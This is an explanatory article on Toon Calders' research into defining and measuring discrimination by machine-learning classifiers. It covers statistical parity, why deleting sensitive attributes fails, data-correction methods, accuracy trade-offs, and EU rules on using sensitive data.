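# Toon Calders on Defining Discrimination in Machine Learning

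## How did Toon Calders define discrimination by a classifier?

Toon Calders is a computer scientist at the University of Antwerp who works on data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data. He was among the first researchers to define discrimination as a number that anyone can compute from a list of decisions. Banks, employers and universities had begun to automate some decisions with rules that software learns from past cases. When the past cases are unfair, the learned rule tends to repeat the unfairness. Calders and his co-authors studied how to measure this unfairness and how to learn a rule that avoids it. Research on these questions is now called fairness-aware machine learning.

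According to his own short biography, Calders received a diploma in mathematics in 1999 and a doctorate in computer science in 2003, both from Antwerp. He was an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology from 2006 to 2012, then moved to the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and has again worked mainly at Antwerp since February 2016. He began researching discrimination at Eindhoven in 2008 with Faisal Kamiran, then his doctoral student, according to the university's *Fairness-aware AI*. Nearly all of this research is joint work, mainly with Kamiran, Mykola Pechenizkiy, Indrė Žliobaitė and Sicco Verwer. Calders and Verwer's *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010) won a Test of Time Award ten years later. The award's chairs praised it as "ahead of the current trend" on fairness in AI, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper*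 (2020).

### Accurate decisions from unfair data

A classifier is a rule that gives each person a positive or negative decision, such as granting or refusing a loan. Software learns the rule from training data, a table in which each row describes one person from a past case. The columns hold the person's attributes, such as age, degree and type of job, and a label, which records the outcome. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, is the share of new cases in which its decision matches the label. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which decisions should not depend.

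Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, illustrated the problem with the example of a bank looking for rich customers. The bank uses data on its current clients to learn how to predict a high income, then sends a special offer to everyone predicted to have one. The current clients with high incomes are mostly men and mostly natives, so native men will receive most of the offers.

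As early as 2009, in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy described the task as finding an accurate model whose predictions are statistically independent of a given binary attribute. If the attribute is sex, for example, men and women should have the same chance of a positive decision. Removing the sex column from the data is not enough to guarantee this, because other columns can carry the same information.

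Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gave a fuller statement. One starts with labelled data, a sensitive attribute with two values, and a judgement about which group is the deprived one; everyone else forms the favoured group. The goal is a classifier that is accurate on future cases and discriminates little on them. The authors added three assumptions, which they called strong:

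- They wanted the most accurate classifier among those with no discrimination, although accuracy here means agreement with labels that may themselves be unfair.
- The classifier should not consult the sensitive attribute when it decides. Doing so could amount to reverse discrimination, for which an organisation might have to answer in court, and it sits badly with the aim of decisions that do not depend on that attribute.
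- The overall share of positive decisions should stay close to the share in the data, since a bank has only so many loans to give and a university only so many places.

Kamiran and Calders had three different situations in mind. In one, an employment bureau wants to partly automate how it matches candidates to jobs, and it labels a match successful if the company hired the candidate. For senior board positions, the companies have systematically favoured white men, so the labels reflect both the companies' needs and their prejudice.

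Their hospital example involves no prejudice. Several researchers each survey patients in a different region, answering vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. If the researcher around Eindhoven answers yes more readily than the others, the pooled data will make Eindhoven's patients look unusually anxious. Anyone who requires independence from the data source here assumes that the differences between regions come from the researchers, not the patients.

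The hardest case is a mortgage lender that uses ethnicity to predict risk. Whether a borrower's family would help after a job loss greatly affects the risk, but the bank can hardly observe it. If family support is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, a model that uses ethnicity as a stand-in will predict risk better. The labels are correct, and no one has to be acting out of ill will. Kamiran and Calders still ruled the practice out, and quoted Turner and Skidmore on lenders who reason this way: "But it is still discrimination, and it is illegal." They compared it to car insurance. Male drivers have more accidents, but the European Court of Justice decided on 1 March 2011 that from 21 December 2012 insurers could no longer charge women less than men.

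The employment bureau's decisions should move closer to merit when it corrects for prejudice. But a mortgage lender that ignores ethnicity gives up real information and will lend to some people who are worse risks than people it turns away. Treating both cases as one problem therefore requires a definition based on how decisions are distributed across the groups, not on whether they are mistaken.

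### The discrimination score

Calders and his co-authors measured the gap between two acceptance rates. The discrimination score of a classifier is

P(positive decision | favoured group) − P(positive decision | deprived group),

where P(… | group) is the proportion within that group. The same subtraction on the recorded labels, in place of the classifier's decisions, gives the discrimination in a dataset.

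Kamiran and Calders illustrated the measure with an invented table of ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women were successful, so the score is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. The table also lists ethnicity. Five of the six native applicants succeeded and only one of the four others did, so the score for ethnicity is 5/6 − 1/4, or about 58 points. The measure handles one attribute and two groups at a time. For an attribute with more than two values, they treat one group as deprived and merge all the rest.

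A score of zero means that both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, a condition called statistical parity or demographic parity. A negative score means that the supposedly deprived group receives positive decisions at a higher rate.

To measure a classifier's discrimination, Kamiran and colleagues set part of the data aside before training, removed the labels, ran the classifier on each person and counted the decisions. This doesn't require knowing who deserved which decision, which is a great advantage when the labels are suspect. It is also the measure's greatest weakness, because a classifier can score zero discrimination by accepting the right number of women but choosing them badly. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues pressed this objection.

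Scoring the data and the classifier separately is useful because the two scores can differ a lot. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012), which named the measure the Calders-Verwer score, gave an example from census data that Calders and Verwer had used. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had a high income, a score of 0.19. After training on these data, a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each attribute as separate evidence, had a score of about 0.34. Kamishima and colleagues attributed the increase to the way learning methods discard rare patterns to generalise, since women with high incomes were rare in the data.

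Why a difference, and not some other comparison? Kamiran and Calders took their reasoning from statistics. Someone who suspects an employer of discrimination compares the proportion of men hired with the proportion of women hired and tests whether chance could account for the gap. In a common version of the two-sample t test, the test statistic is

(x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two hiring rates, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations within the groups, and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. The numerator is the discrimination score. The fraction as a whole grows with the size of the sample, so it helps to establish that a gap exists but is a poor guide to how serious the gap is. For that, the authors thought, the numerator was a reasonable choice. They did not claim it was the only one. Similar arguments, they granted, support a ratio of the two rates, or measures from information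 theory of how much the sensitive attribute reveals about the decision. They preferred the difference because it made statistical sense and its meaning was easy to grasp.

With two groups and two possible decisions, equal acceptance rates mean a difference of 0, a ratio of 1 and no shared information between group and decision (the quantity on which Kamishima and colleagues built their own index), so the same classifiers count as free of discrimination under all these measures. The choice of measure does affect how severe discrimination appears. Acceptance rates of 50% and 45% are five percentage points apart, and so are rates of 6% and 1%, but in the second case a member of the favoured group is six times as likely to be accepted. Kamiran and Calders assumed that neither rate is extreme, which excludes such cases. That assumption fails for very selective jobs or courses, where the difference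 can make a large disadvantage look small.

### Differences that have an explanation

A more basic objection is that groups may differ in ways that are legitimately relevant to the decision. Among the ten job applicants, all four who applied for board jobs succeeded, three men and one woman. All three who applied for jobs in education failed, and all three were women. In healthcare, one of two men succeeded and so did the only woman. In both types of job that men and women applied for, the women did at least as well as the men, yet the score is 40 points against them. The data are invented, so they are not evidence about employers, but they show that the score can reflect differences in the jobs people applied for. Kamiran and colleagues acknowledged this limit and confined their chapter to situations in which no other attribute can justify the gap.

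In 2011, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders addressed the other situations in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. In their census data, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4, while their average annual incomes were $10,900 and $30,400. Six more hours a week can hardly explain an income nearly three times as high, and they did not suggest that it does. They argued that if a method forces the average incomes to be equal, men will be paid less than women for the same hours. They called this reverse discrimination and considered it undesirable too.

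Their remedy was to split the score into two parts:

total score = explainable part + "bad" part.

The split requires an explanatory attribute, which is related to the sensitive attribute and gives objective information about the outcome. Žliobaitė and colleagues gave the example of a fictitious university where men and women apply to different programmes. Medicine is harder to get into than computer science, and most of the women apply to medicine.

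| | Medicine | Computer science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who apply | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Men who apply | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Equal treatment: women / men admitted | 20% / 20% | 40% / 40% | 24% / 36% |
| Biased treatment: women / men admitted | 15% / 25% | 35% / 45% | 19% / 41% |

Under equal treatment neither programme favours anyone, but the score is still 12 points, entirely because of where people apply. Under biased treatment the score rises to 22 points, and the question is how much of this the choice of programme still explains.

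To answer it, the authors first ask what each programme's admission rate would have been without bias. They take the plain average of the men's and the women's rates, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explainable part is then the gap that would remain if everyone faced these corrected rates:

explainable part = Σ [P(programme | men) − P(programme | women)] × corrected rate of the programme.

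For the university this is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40%, or 12 points. The other 10 of the 22 points are bad discrimination.

The plain average assumes that a biased decision maker assesses each candidate fairly, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women. On that model, roughly as many men per hundred gain from the bias as women lose, and the fair rate lies halfway between the men's and women's rates. Using each programme's actual admission rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would increase the explainable part to 15.6 points and reduce the bad part to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues rejected this because it makes a programme look more selective merely for having many female applicants who suffered from the bias, so discrimination by sex would become discrimination by programme. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes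 the size of the "bad" part depend on a theory of the bias as well as on the data.

Splitting the score can also reveal discrimination that the total hides. Suppose the biased university keeps its admission rates, but 80% of the men now apply to medicine and 80% of the women to computer science. The university then admits 31% of the women and 29% of the men, a score of −2 that appears to show a slight advantage for women, but the bad part is still 10 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated data and recognised it as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They also cited the best-known real case, graduate admissions at Berkeley for the fall of 1973. Berkeley admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants, but comparing applicants within each department showed a small, statistically significant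 bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

The amount of discrimination measured then depends on which attributes may count as explanations, and no formula can settle that. In the census data, the attribute "relationship", with values such as husband and wife, accounts for a large part of the income gap between the sexes, but only because it largely reveals a person's sex. Calders and his co-authors thought working hours were a fair reason for a difference in pay, but they left the decision about which attributes to accept to the law or to experts in the field. They also assumed that the bias in the historical data came only from direct discrimination by sex. If a university had made medicine hard to enter because women wanted to study it, their formula would count the resulting gap as "explainable".

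### Does the measure match the law?

In the journal version of this work, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders replaced "bad" with the stronger word "illegal". Later surveys kept that term. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes explainable discrimination as acceptable and legal. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) repeats the formula under the heading of illegal discrimination and draws the same contrast between working hours and being a husband or wife.

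Lawyers would be slower to accept the equation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argued that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing inequality as well as stopping new acts of discrimination. They divided fairness metrics into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" ones according to how each handles the inequality already in the data, and recommended the transforming kind. Someone who uses a bias preserving metric to make decisions about individuals may have to justify the result, because it can give rise to prima facie discrimination. Their opening example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic had closed the exam halls. In their view, the algorithm worked as designed when it matched grades to each school's past results, and so marked down strong pupils at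 schools that had done poorly before.

Statistical parity seems to fare rather well here because it does not take past outcomes as its standard. The split score is harder to classify, since it takes its corrected admission rates from past data and accepts the applicants' choice of programme as given. A lawyer concerned with substantive equality would ask why so few women applied to computer science.

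The same three authors did find a use for comparisons within groups of similar cases in a separate paper. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) proposed a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which checks whether, among people who are alike on some legitimate factor, a protected group makes up a larger share of those refused than of those accepted. This is similar to comparing men and women programme by programme, but they offered it as statistical evidence for a court to weigh and left the judge to decide what is illegal. For the United Kingdom and other common-law countries, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) started from the principles of the law and derived a formal definition of discrimination from them, which is the opposite direction from the one Calders and his colleagues took.

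## Why did he argue that deleting the sensitive attribute does not work?

Deleting the column that records sex may not stop a classifier from discriminating by sex, because other columns can carry the same information. Kamiran and Calders called this the redlining effect.

The word "redlining" comes from American mortgage lending. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew city maps that marked in red the neighbourhoods it considered riskiest for lenders, and many of these were Black neighbourhoods. A bank that refuses loans by neighbourhood can therefore exclude many Black applicants without asking about anyone's race. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) gives Amazon's free same-day delivery as a modern case. Bloomberg reported in 2016 that the service left out many mostly Black neighbourhoods, although Amazon said race played no part in its choices.

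### How the bias survives

Suppose that companies have favoured men when hiring, as in the employment bureau example. Each label, hired or not hired, then depends partly on the candidate's sex. Men and women also differ on average in other columns, such as working hours or type of job. Learning software looks for the columns that best predict the labels, and these columns help because they are correlated with sex, which affected the hiring. Deleting the sex column makes them more useful for prediction, so the learned rule relies on them more.

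Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gave an example small enough to check by hand. It builds on joint work with Calders, in which the two traced discriminatory models to training data that are incorrect, incomplete or badly sampled. In an invented society, monthly pay follows the rule

salary = 1000 + 100 × years of education − 500 × immigrant,

where "immigrant" is 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives. A data scientist has records of five immigrants and five natives, does not know the rule, and leaves ethnicity out on principle. The standard method of fitting a straight line then gives

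salary = 602 + 128 × years of education.

A year of education now appears to be worth 128 instead of 100. Immigrants in these data have less education, so low education partly stands in for being an immigrant, and the fitted line charges some of the ethnic penalty to it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and its size follows from a formula:

error in the education coefficient = β × Cov(education, immigrant) / Var(education).

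Here β is the true penalty of −500. The fraction is about −0.056, which means that the chance of being an immigrant is 5.6 percentage points lower for each extra year of education. Multiplying the two gives the extra 28. The error disappears only if there was no penalty or if education and ethnicity are unrelated, so collecting more data does not remove it.

Žliobaitė proposed fitting the model with ethnicity included, which recovers the true rule, and then replacing the ethnicity term with the same constant for everyone. Choosing the constant requires a judgement about whose pay was wrong. The constant should be 0 if natives were paid correctly and −500 if immigrants were. Žliobaitė suggested using the average penalty across the data, which is −250 here.

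| Years of education | Actual pay, native / immigrant | Ethnicity deleted | Ethnicity replaced by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 / 600 | 730 | 850 |
| 10 | 2,000 / 1,500 | 1,882 | 1,750 |

Žliobaitė concluded that deletion is "likely to amplify discrimination", but the example does not support a claim that strong. Natives in the data earn 760 more than immigrants on average, and the model without ethnicity reduces this gap to 333. Education at its true rate explains 260 of the remaining gap, so about 73 of the original penalty of 500 survives. Deletion changes who bears the penalty, since a native with one year of education loses 120 compared with the last column, while an immigrant with ten years gains 132. In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018), Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi later based a general fairness criterion on the same statistical idea and called their method "train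 then mask".

### What deletion achieved in real data

Kamiran and Calders tested the effect on four datasets using decision trees, which classify people through a series of questions about their attributes. They trained the trees once with the sensitive attribute and once without it, and computed the discrimination score each time.

| Dataset | Score with the attribute | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
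| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| Census Income (United States) | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| Communities and Crimes (United States) | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% |

In both censuses, the sensitive attribute is sex. The trees predict whether a person has a high income in the American data and a prestigious occupation in the Dutch data. Each row of Communities and Crimes describes a place, and the trees predict whether it has a lot of violent crime. The sensitive attribute there is whether the place's share of Black residents exceeds a threshold.

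Deletion changed the score little on three of the datasets, and on Census Income the score even rose slightly. On the Dutch data, deletion almost halved it. The authors took the results as clear confirmation of the redlining effect. The results do support the claim that deletion does not always remove discrimination, but they don't show that deletion is useless. Its effect presumably depends on how well the other columns predict the deleted one. Census Income has a "relationship" column whose values include "husband" and "wife", so deleting sex removes very little information.

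Later tests also had mixed results. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) repeated the test on the same American census data with several learning methods, and deletion barely changed accuracy or the ratio of acceptance rates. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) covered four policy problems. Deletion somewhat reduced the disparities in school crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, but did not remove them. It had no effect in housing safety, and it made the models for inmates' mental health slightly less fair.

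Deletion can make things worse because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. In an example from *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, an employer predicts job performance from university grades. If the link between grades and performance is different for people whose parents did not attend university, a model that includes parental education can account for the difference, but a model without it has to apply the same link to everyone.

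### Why not delete the proxies as well?

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984 forbids less favourable treatment because of a person's sex or because of "a characteristic that appertains generally to persons of" that sex. Kamiran and Calders pointed out that someone who only deletes the sex column could still break this law.

They also tried removing the sensitive attribute together with one or more of the columns most correlated with it, a method they called suppression. Removing more columns reduced discrimination but also accuracy, because a proxy usually carries legitimate information too. In the salary example, education is a proxy for ethnicity but also the only proper basis for pay. Without it, the model would recommend a salary of 1,280 for everyone. Suppression also measures each column's correlation separately, so it can miss several weakly correlated columns that together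 reveal a person's sex quite reliably.

### Using the attribute to correct the training data

Kamiran and Calders instead proposed keeping the sensitive attribute during training. They developed several ways to use it to remove the discrimination from the training data, and then trained an ordinary classifier that does not need the attribute to make a decision.

Reweighing leaves every label as it is but makes some people count for more than others. Each combination of group and label receives the weight

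weight = expected share / observed share,

where the expected share is the one the combination would have if group and label were independent. Among the ten job applicants from the earlier example, half are women and 60% were successful, so successful women should make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the table. They make up only 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.5.

| | Number | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted number |
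|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unsuccessful women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Successful men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Unsuccessful men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, three out of five applicants in each group count as successful, so the score is zero. A column that predicted success only because it was correlated with the applicant's sex no longer predicts it.

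Massaging changes the labels themselves, which the authors admitted was rather intrusive. It starts with a ranker, a model that scores people by how likely they are to belong in the positive class. Unsuccessful members of the deprived group are candidates for promotion, starting with the highest score, and successful members of the favoured group are candidates for demotion, starting with the lowest. The number of pairs to change is

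score × deprived group × favoured group / everyone,

which for the ten applicants is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The ranker gives the three unsuccessful women probabilities of 40%, 2% and 2%, and the four successful men 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. Massaging therefore relabels the woman at 40% as successful and the man at 69% as unsuccessful. One promotion and one demotion bring both groups to three out of five. Choosing borderline cases keeps the damage to accuracy small.

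Removing the discrimination by sex in this example increases the discrimination by ethnicity, a side effect that Kamiran and Calders did not mention. The demoted man was the only successful applicant who was not a native, and the promoted woman was the only unsuccessful native, so changing their outcomes raises the discrimination score for ethnicity from 58 points to 100. Reweighing by sex also raises it, to about 70. An example with ten invented people proves little about real data, but it shows why a correction for one attribute needs a check on the others. Kamiran and Calders did list combinations of sensitive attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, among the problems they had left open.

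Some learning methods cannot handle weights, so the third technique changes how often people appear in the data. In an example with 40 people, the deprived group has 8 positive and 12 negative labels, and the favoured group has 12 positive and 8 negative. Without discrimination, each group would have 10 of each. Uniform sampling reaches these numbers by duplicating and dropping people at random within each of the four combinations of group and label. Preferential sampling chooses people near the borderline, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects close decisions. It drops the two rejected members of the deprived group who came closest to acceptance and the two accepted members of the favoured group closest to rejection. It also duplicates the lowest-scoring accepted members of the deprived group and the highest-scoring rejected members of the favoured group.

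On Census Income, a classifier that classifies each person by the seven most similar people in the training data had a discrimination score of 17.93%. Deleting sex lowered the score only slightly, while preferential sampling lowered it to 0.11%. A decision tree still had a score of 3.32% after preferential sampling. Correcting the training data does not guarantee a score of zero, because the remaining attributes can differ between the groups in ways that affect the predictions.

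### Using the attribute when making decisions

Calders has changed his position on whether the finished classifier may use the sensitive attribute. One of the three methods in his 2010 paper with Verwer trained a separate model for each group, so a user had to know an applicant's group to pick the right model. Two years later, he and Kamiran rejected any such use as "contradictory" in the second of their three assumptions.

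They avoided using the attribute for predictions although they knew that using it could give better results. In their analysis, the best approach was to set a separate cut-off score for each group on a ranker, so that only the least certain decisions changed. They treated this as a theoretical upper limit that a classifier without the attribute could approach but not beat, and called it unsuitable for their purposes. Avoiding the attribute seems to have made little difference in practice, since the results were very similar when they repeated the Census Income experiments and let the classifiers use sex to make predictions.

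Twelve years later Calders endorsed separate cut-offs. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, imagined a college that uses a model to predict which applicants will be good students. A smaller share of the admitted men than of the admitted women turn out to be good students, which suggests that the model is stricter with women. The college has to bring the two shares together. It could lower the cut-off for women and admit those who narrowly missed out, or it could admit a few women whom it expects to drop out. Favier and Calders called the lower cut-off "the correct ethical solution", and applying it requires the college to take each applicant's sex into account.

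Their reasons were that social bias may have skewed the data on the two groups, and that affirmative action policies may require different criteria. This reverses the 2012 rule, though only for a hypothetical case where the alternative is clearly worse. It also does not resolve the earlier legal concern, since a rejected man could still complain that a woman with his score would have got in. Žliobaitė has kept to the older division, recommending in the University of Helsinki's *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data* that software be given sensitive information during training but not as an input for decisions.

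### Who may hold the sensitive data?

All these methods require data on who belongs to which group, as does computing the discrimination score. Many organisations lack this data, often on purpose. According to Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, "fairness through unawareness", which means withholding sensitive attributes from the person or system making the decision, is still the dominant approach in law and public debate. Germany's largest credit bureau, Schufa, excludes gender from its scoring. Hinsch credits the strategy with real progress since the 1960s but considers it futile against modern scoring, because any sufficiently rich dataset will almost inevitably contain proxies for every protected attribute. It may even hurt the people it is meant to protect. Some inconclusive evidence suggests that women are often better credit risks than men, and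 if so, including gender could improve their scores. Hinsch also notes that Höltgen and Oliver (2025) assess unawareness more favourably.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation in principle bans the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity and religion but not sex or age. As IAPP's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* explains, an organisation may therefore be unable to check whether its system discriminates by ethnicity, because it does not know the applicants' ethnicity.

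Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, as an exception, to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum (2025) analysed this exception in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The new article keeps the strict necessity standard, which negotiators reinstated, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An organisation may use special categories of data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must also limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

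The new article extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, such as tools that score applications for public permits. It does not require these organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but the same regulation postponed this duty to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

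Article 4a fits the methods of 2012 fairly well. A bank could use ethnicity to reweigh its training data, train its classifier and then delete the ethnicity column. Separate thresholds for ethnic groups would be much harder to justify under the article, because the bank would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the system. The ban on access by other parties could also be a problem for outside auditors, who need the ethnicity data to calculate a discrimination score.

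## Does removing discrimination cost accuracy?

In his early work, Calders held that removing discrimination reduces accuracy, because a classifier that must accept both groups at the same rate will match fewer of the labels in the data. In 2012, Kamiran and Calders calculated how many fewer. Calders' later work treats this trade-off as false, because the labels used to measure accuracy may be unfair.

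### The price of equal rates

Consider a perfect classifier, whose decision matches the label for every person. Its discrimination score is the same as the score of the data. Lowering the score means changing some decisions, and every change is an error. If the total number of positive decisions has to stay the same, the smallest possible loss is

accuracy lost = 2 × (deprived share) × (favoured share) × (reduction in the score),

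where the shares are the two groups' proportions of the population.

The proof rests on counting errors. Only two changes lower the score: accepting a member of the deprived group whose label is negative, and rejecting a member of the favoured group whose label is positive. The best classifier makes no other errors, and it makes equal numbers of these two to keep the total fixed. With M of each among n people, accuracy falls by 2M/n. The deprived group's acceptance rate rises by M divided by its size and the favoured group's rate falls by M divided by its size, so the score falls by

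M/deprived + M/favoured = M × n / (deprived × favoured).

Dividing the loss by this reduction gives the factor in the formula.

The Census Income data contain 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the discrimination score is 19.45%. If the number of acceptances stays fixed, each one-point reduction in the score lowers accuracy by 0.44 points, so removing all the discrimination lowers it by about 8.6 points. This corresponds to accepting about 2,105 women with low incomes and rejecting as many men with high incomes. If the number of acceptances can grow, the accuracy lost per point of reduction equals the smaller group's share of the population. Accepting about 3,150 more women would then be enough, and accuracy would fall by 6.4 points. With a fixed number of acceptances, the loss per point of reduction is largest when the groups are the same size, at half a point. When the deprived group is 5%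 of the population, it is less than a tenth of a point.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so some of the changes will correct errors. If a classifier is right 86% of the time and someone changes its decisions at random within each group, 86% of the changes create an error and 14% remove one. Each change therefore adds 0.72 errors on average, instead of one. In general, the loss in the formula shrinks by the factor (2 × accuracy − 1) but stays proportional to the reduction in the score.

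### Changing only the close cases

A ranker makes it possible to choose which decisions to change. Kamiran and Calders analysed using a separate cut-off for each group, which affects only people in the deprived group who narrowly missed out and people in the favoured group who barely got in. The first changes therefore reduce accuracy very little, but each further change reduces it more as the cut-offs move towards clearer cases. On Census Income, separate cut-offs lost considerably less accuracy than random changes with all three learning methods they tried.

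They did not prove that separate cut-offs were the best possible solution, but Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) did so for pretrial detention decisions in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They measured a rule's value as the violent crime it prevents minus a fixed cost for every person detained. Statistical parity requires a court to detain the same proportion of each group, so the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people within each group, which means using a separate cut-off for each. They also showed that a version of massaging that Kamiran and colleagues had designed for explainable discrimination produces suboptimal cut-offs.

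Removing discrimination can reduce accuracy substantially. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and supposed that the court detains 30% of them. A single risk threshold would detain 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white ones. If the court instead detained both groups at equal rates, 17% of the detainees would be people whom the single threshold would release, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 9%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also saw a problem in principle, since separate thresholds for each race hold people to different standards.

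Calders and Verwer had built a method of this type in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. The simplest of their three approaches changes the probability of a positive decision within a single model. Another trains one naive Bayes model per group, then balances the two in small steps. While the score is above zero, the method checks whether the models accept fewer people in total than were accepted in the data. If so, it makes acceptance slightly more likely for the deprived group; if not, slightly less likely for the favoured group. In a naive Bayes model, this has the same effect as moving a group's cut-off.

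Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, found that the two-model method combined accuracy and fairness better than rival methods. They attributed this to its counting actual decisions, while its rivals equalised the probabilities inside a model. Decisions can differ a lot between groups even when average probabilities are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a 40% chance of belonging in the positive class, while the other group is split evenly between 0% and 80%. The averages are equal, but a cut-off of 50% accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second. When Kamishima and colleagues changed two of the rival methods to count decisions, those methods became drastically fairer.

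### The measured cost

Kamiran and Calders' methods correct the training data instead of moving cut-offs. On Census Income, preferential sampling, which duplicates and drops borderline cases, lowered a decision tree's discrimination score from 16.48% to 3.32%. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, from 86.05% to 84.3%. By their formula, random changes would have lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points for the same reduction in discrimination. The tree could use a person's sex in its decisions, which made little difference. On the Dutch census and the American crime data, scores of around 40% also fell considerably with little loss of accuracy. For scores between 0 and 4% on Census Income, their methods clearly beat the best result from the 2010 paper with Verwer.

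The choice of learning method also affects the trade-off between accuracy and discrimination. Kamiran and Calders massaged the data and then classified each person by the 1 to 19 most similar people in it. With more neighbours, the classifier became more accurate but also discriminated more. They suggested that users who care most about low discrimination choose a learning method that is sensitive to small changes in the data, because the corrections have more effect on it.

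Žliobaitė warned in 2015 that such comparisons can mislead when classifiers accept different proportions of people. A rule that rejects everyone has a score of zero, and it would be right about 76% of the time on the Census Income dataset, where most people have low incomes. A classifier can therefore lower its score by accepting fewer people. Kamiran and Calders wanted the overall acceptance rate to stay close to the rate in the data, but a reader can't tell from accuracy and the score alone whether it did.

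### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume the recorded labels are correct. Even the estimate for Broward County counts arrests for violent crime, which may not match the crimes people committed. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable" if a biased process produced the labels. They insisted on it anyway because any alternative requires assumptions about whose labels are wrong, and a test based on those assumptions would favour methods that make the same ones. Where the labels are correct, as in their mortgage example, they thought accuracy was clearly the right goal.

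If prejudice has made some of the labels wrong, removing discrimination can increase accuracy. Suppose the Census Income numbers described hiring decisions, and prejudice had given the wrong label to exactly the 2,105 women and 2,105 men whose decisions change. The classifier that matches every recorded label would then be wrong about 8.6% of the people, and the one with equal rates would be wrong about nobody. Equalizing the rates would raise accuracy by 8.6 points instead of lowering it by that amount. In practice nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, so a correction is likely to fix some and make others wrong.

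Calders and Verwer had already tried to infer the right labels in 2010. Their remaining model adds a hidden variable for the label a person would have received without discrimination. They fitted it by expectation maximization, a standard procedure for models with unobserved variables. The procedure starts with a guess at the model, uses that guess to estimate each person's hidden label, refits the model to those estimates, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It was not reliable, and Calders and his later co-authors cited the 2010 paper when noting that expectation maximization may fail on such problems.

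### Accuracy in a fair world

In *Introduction to the special section on bias and fairness in AI*, Calders, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2021) described much of the field's research as optimisation that keeps predictions good while meeting a fairness constraint. In his 2024 keynote *Unfair you say?*, Calders called this approach "the old way" and proposed a replacement on his closing slide: "Ethical machine learning is maximizing accuracy in a fair world".

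In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues assume that a biased process turned an unobservable fair world into the data we have. They judge a model by how accurate it would be in the fair world. If that world satisfies a fairness condition, a model that reproduces that world also satisfies the condition, so fairness and accuracy no longer conflict. They call the usual trade-off false because it comes from measuring both on biased data.

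Their argument is convincing for an employer with prejudiced records, but much less so for the mortgage lender, whose repayment records are correct. Lending at equal rates would cost that bank money. Defining the fair world as one where every ethnic group has the same family support removes the mathematical conflict between accuracy and fairness, but the bank would still lose money.

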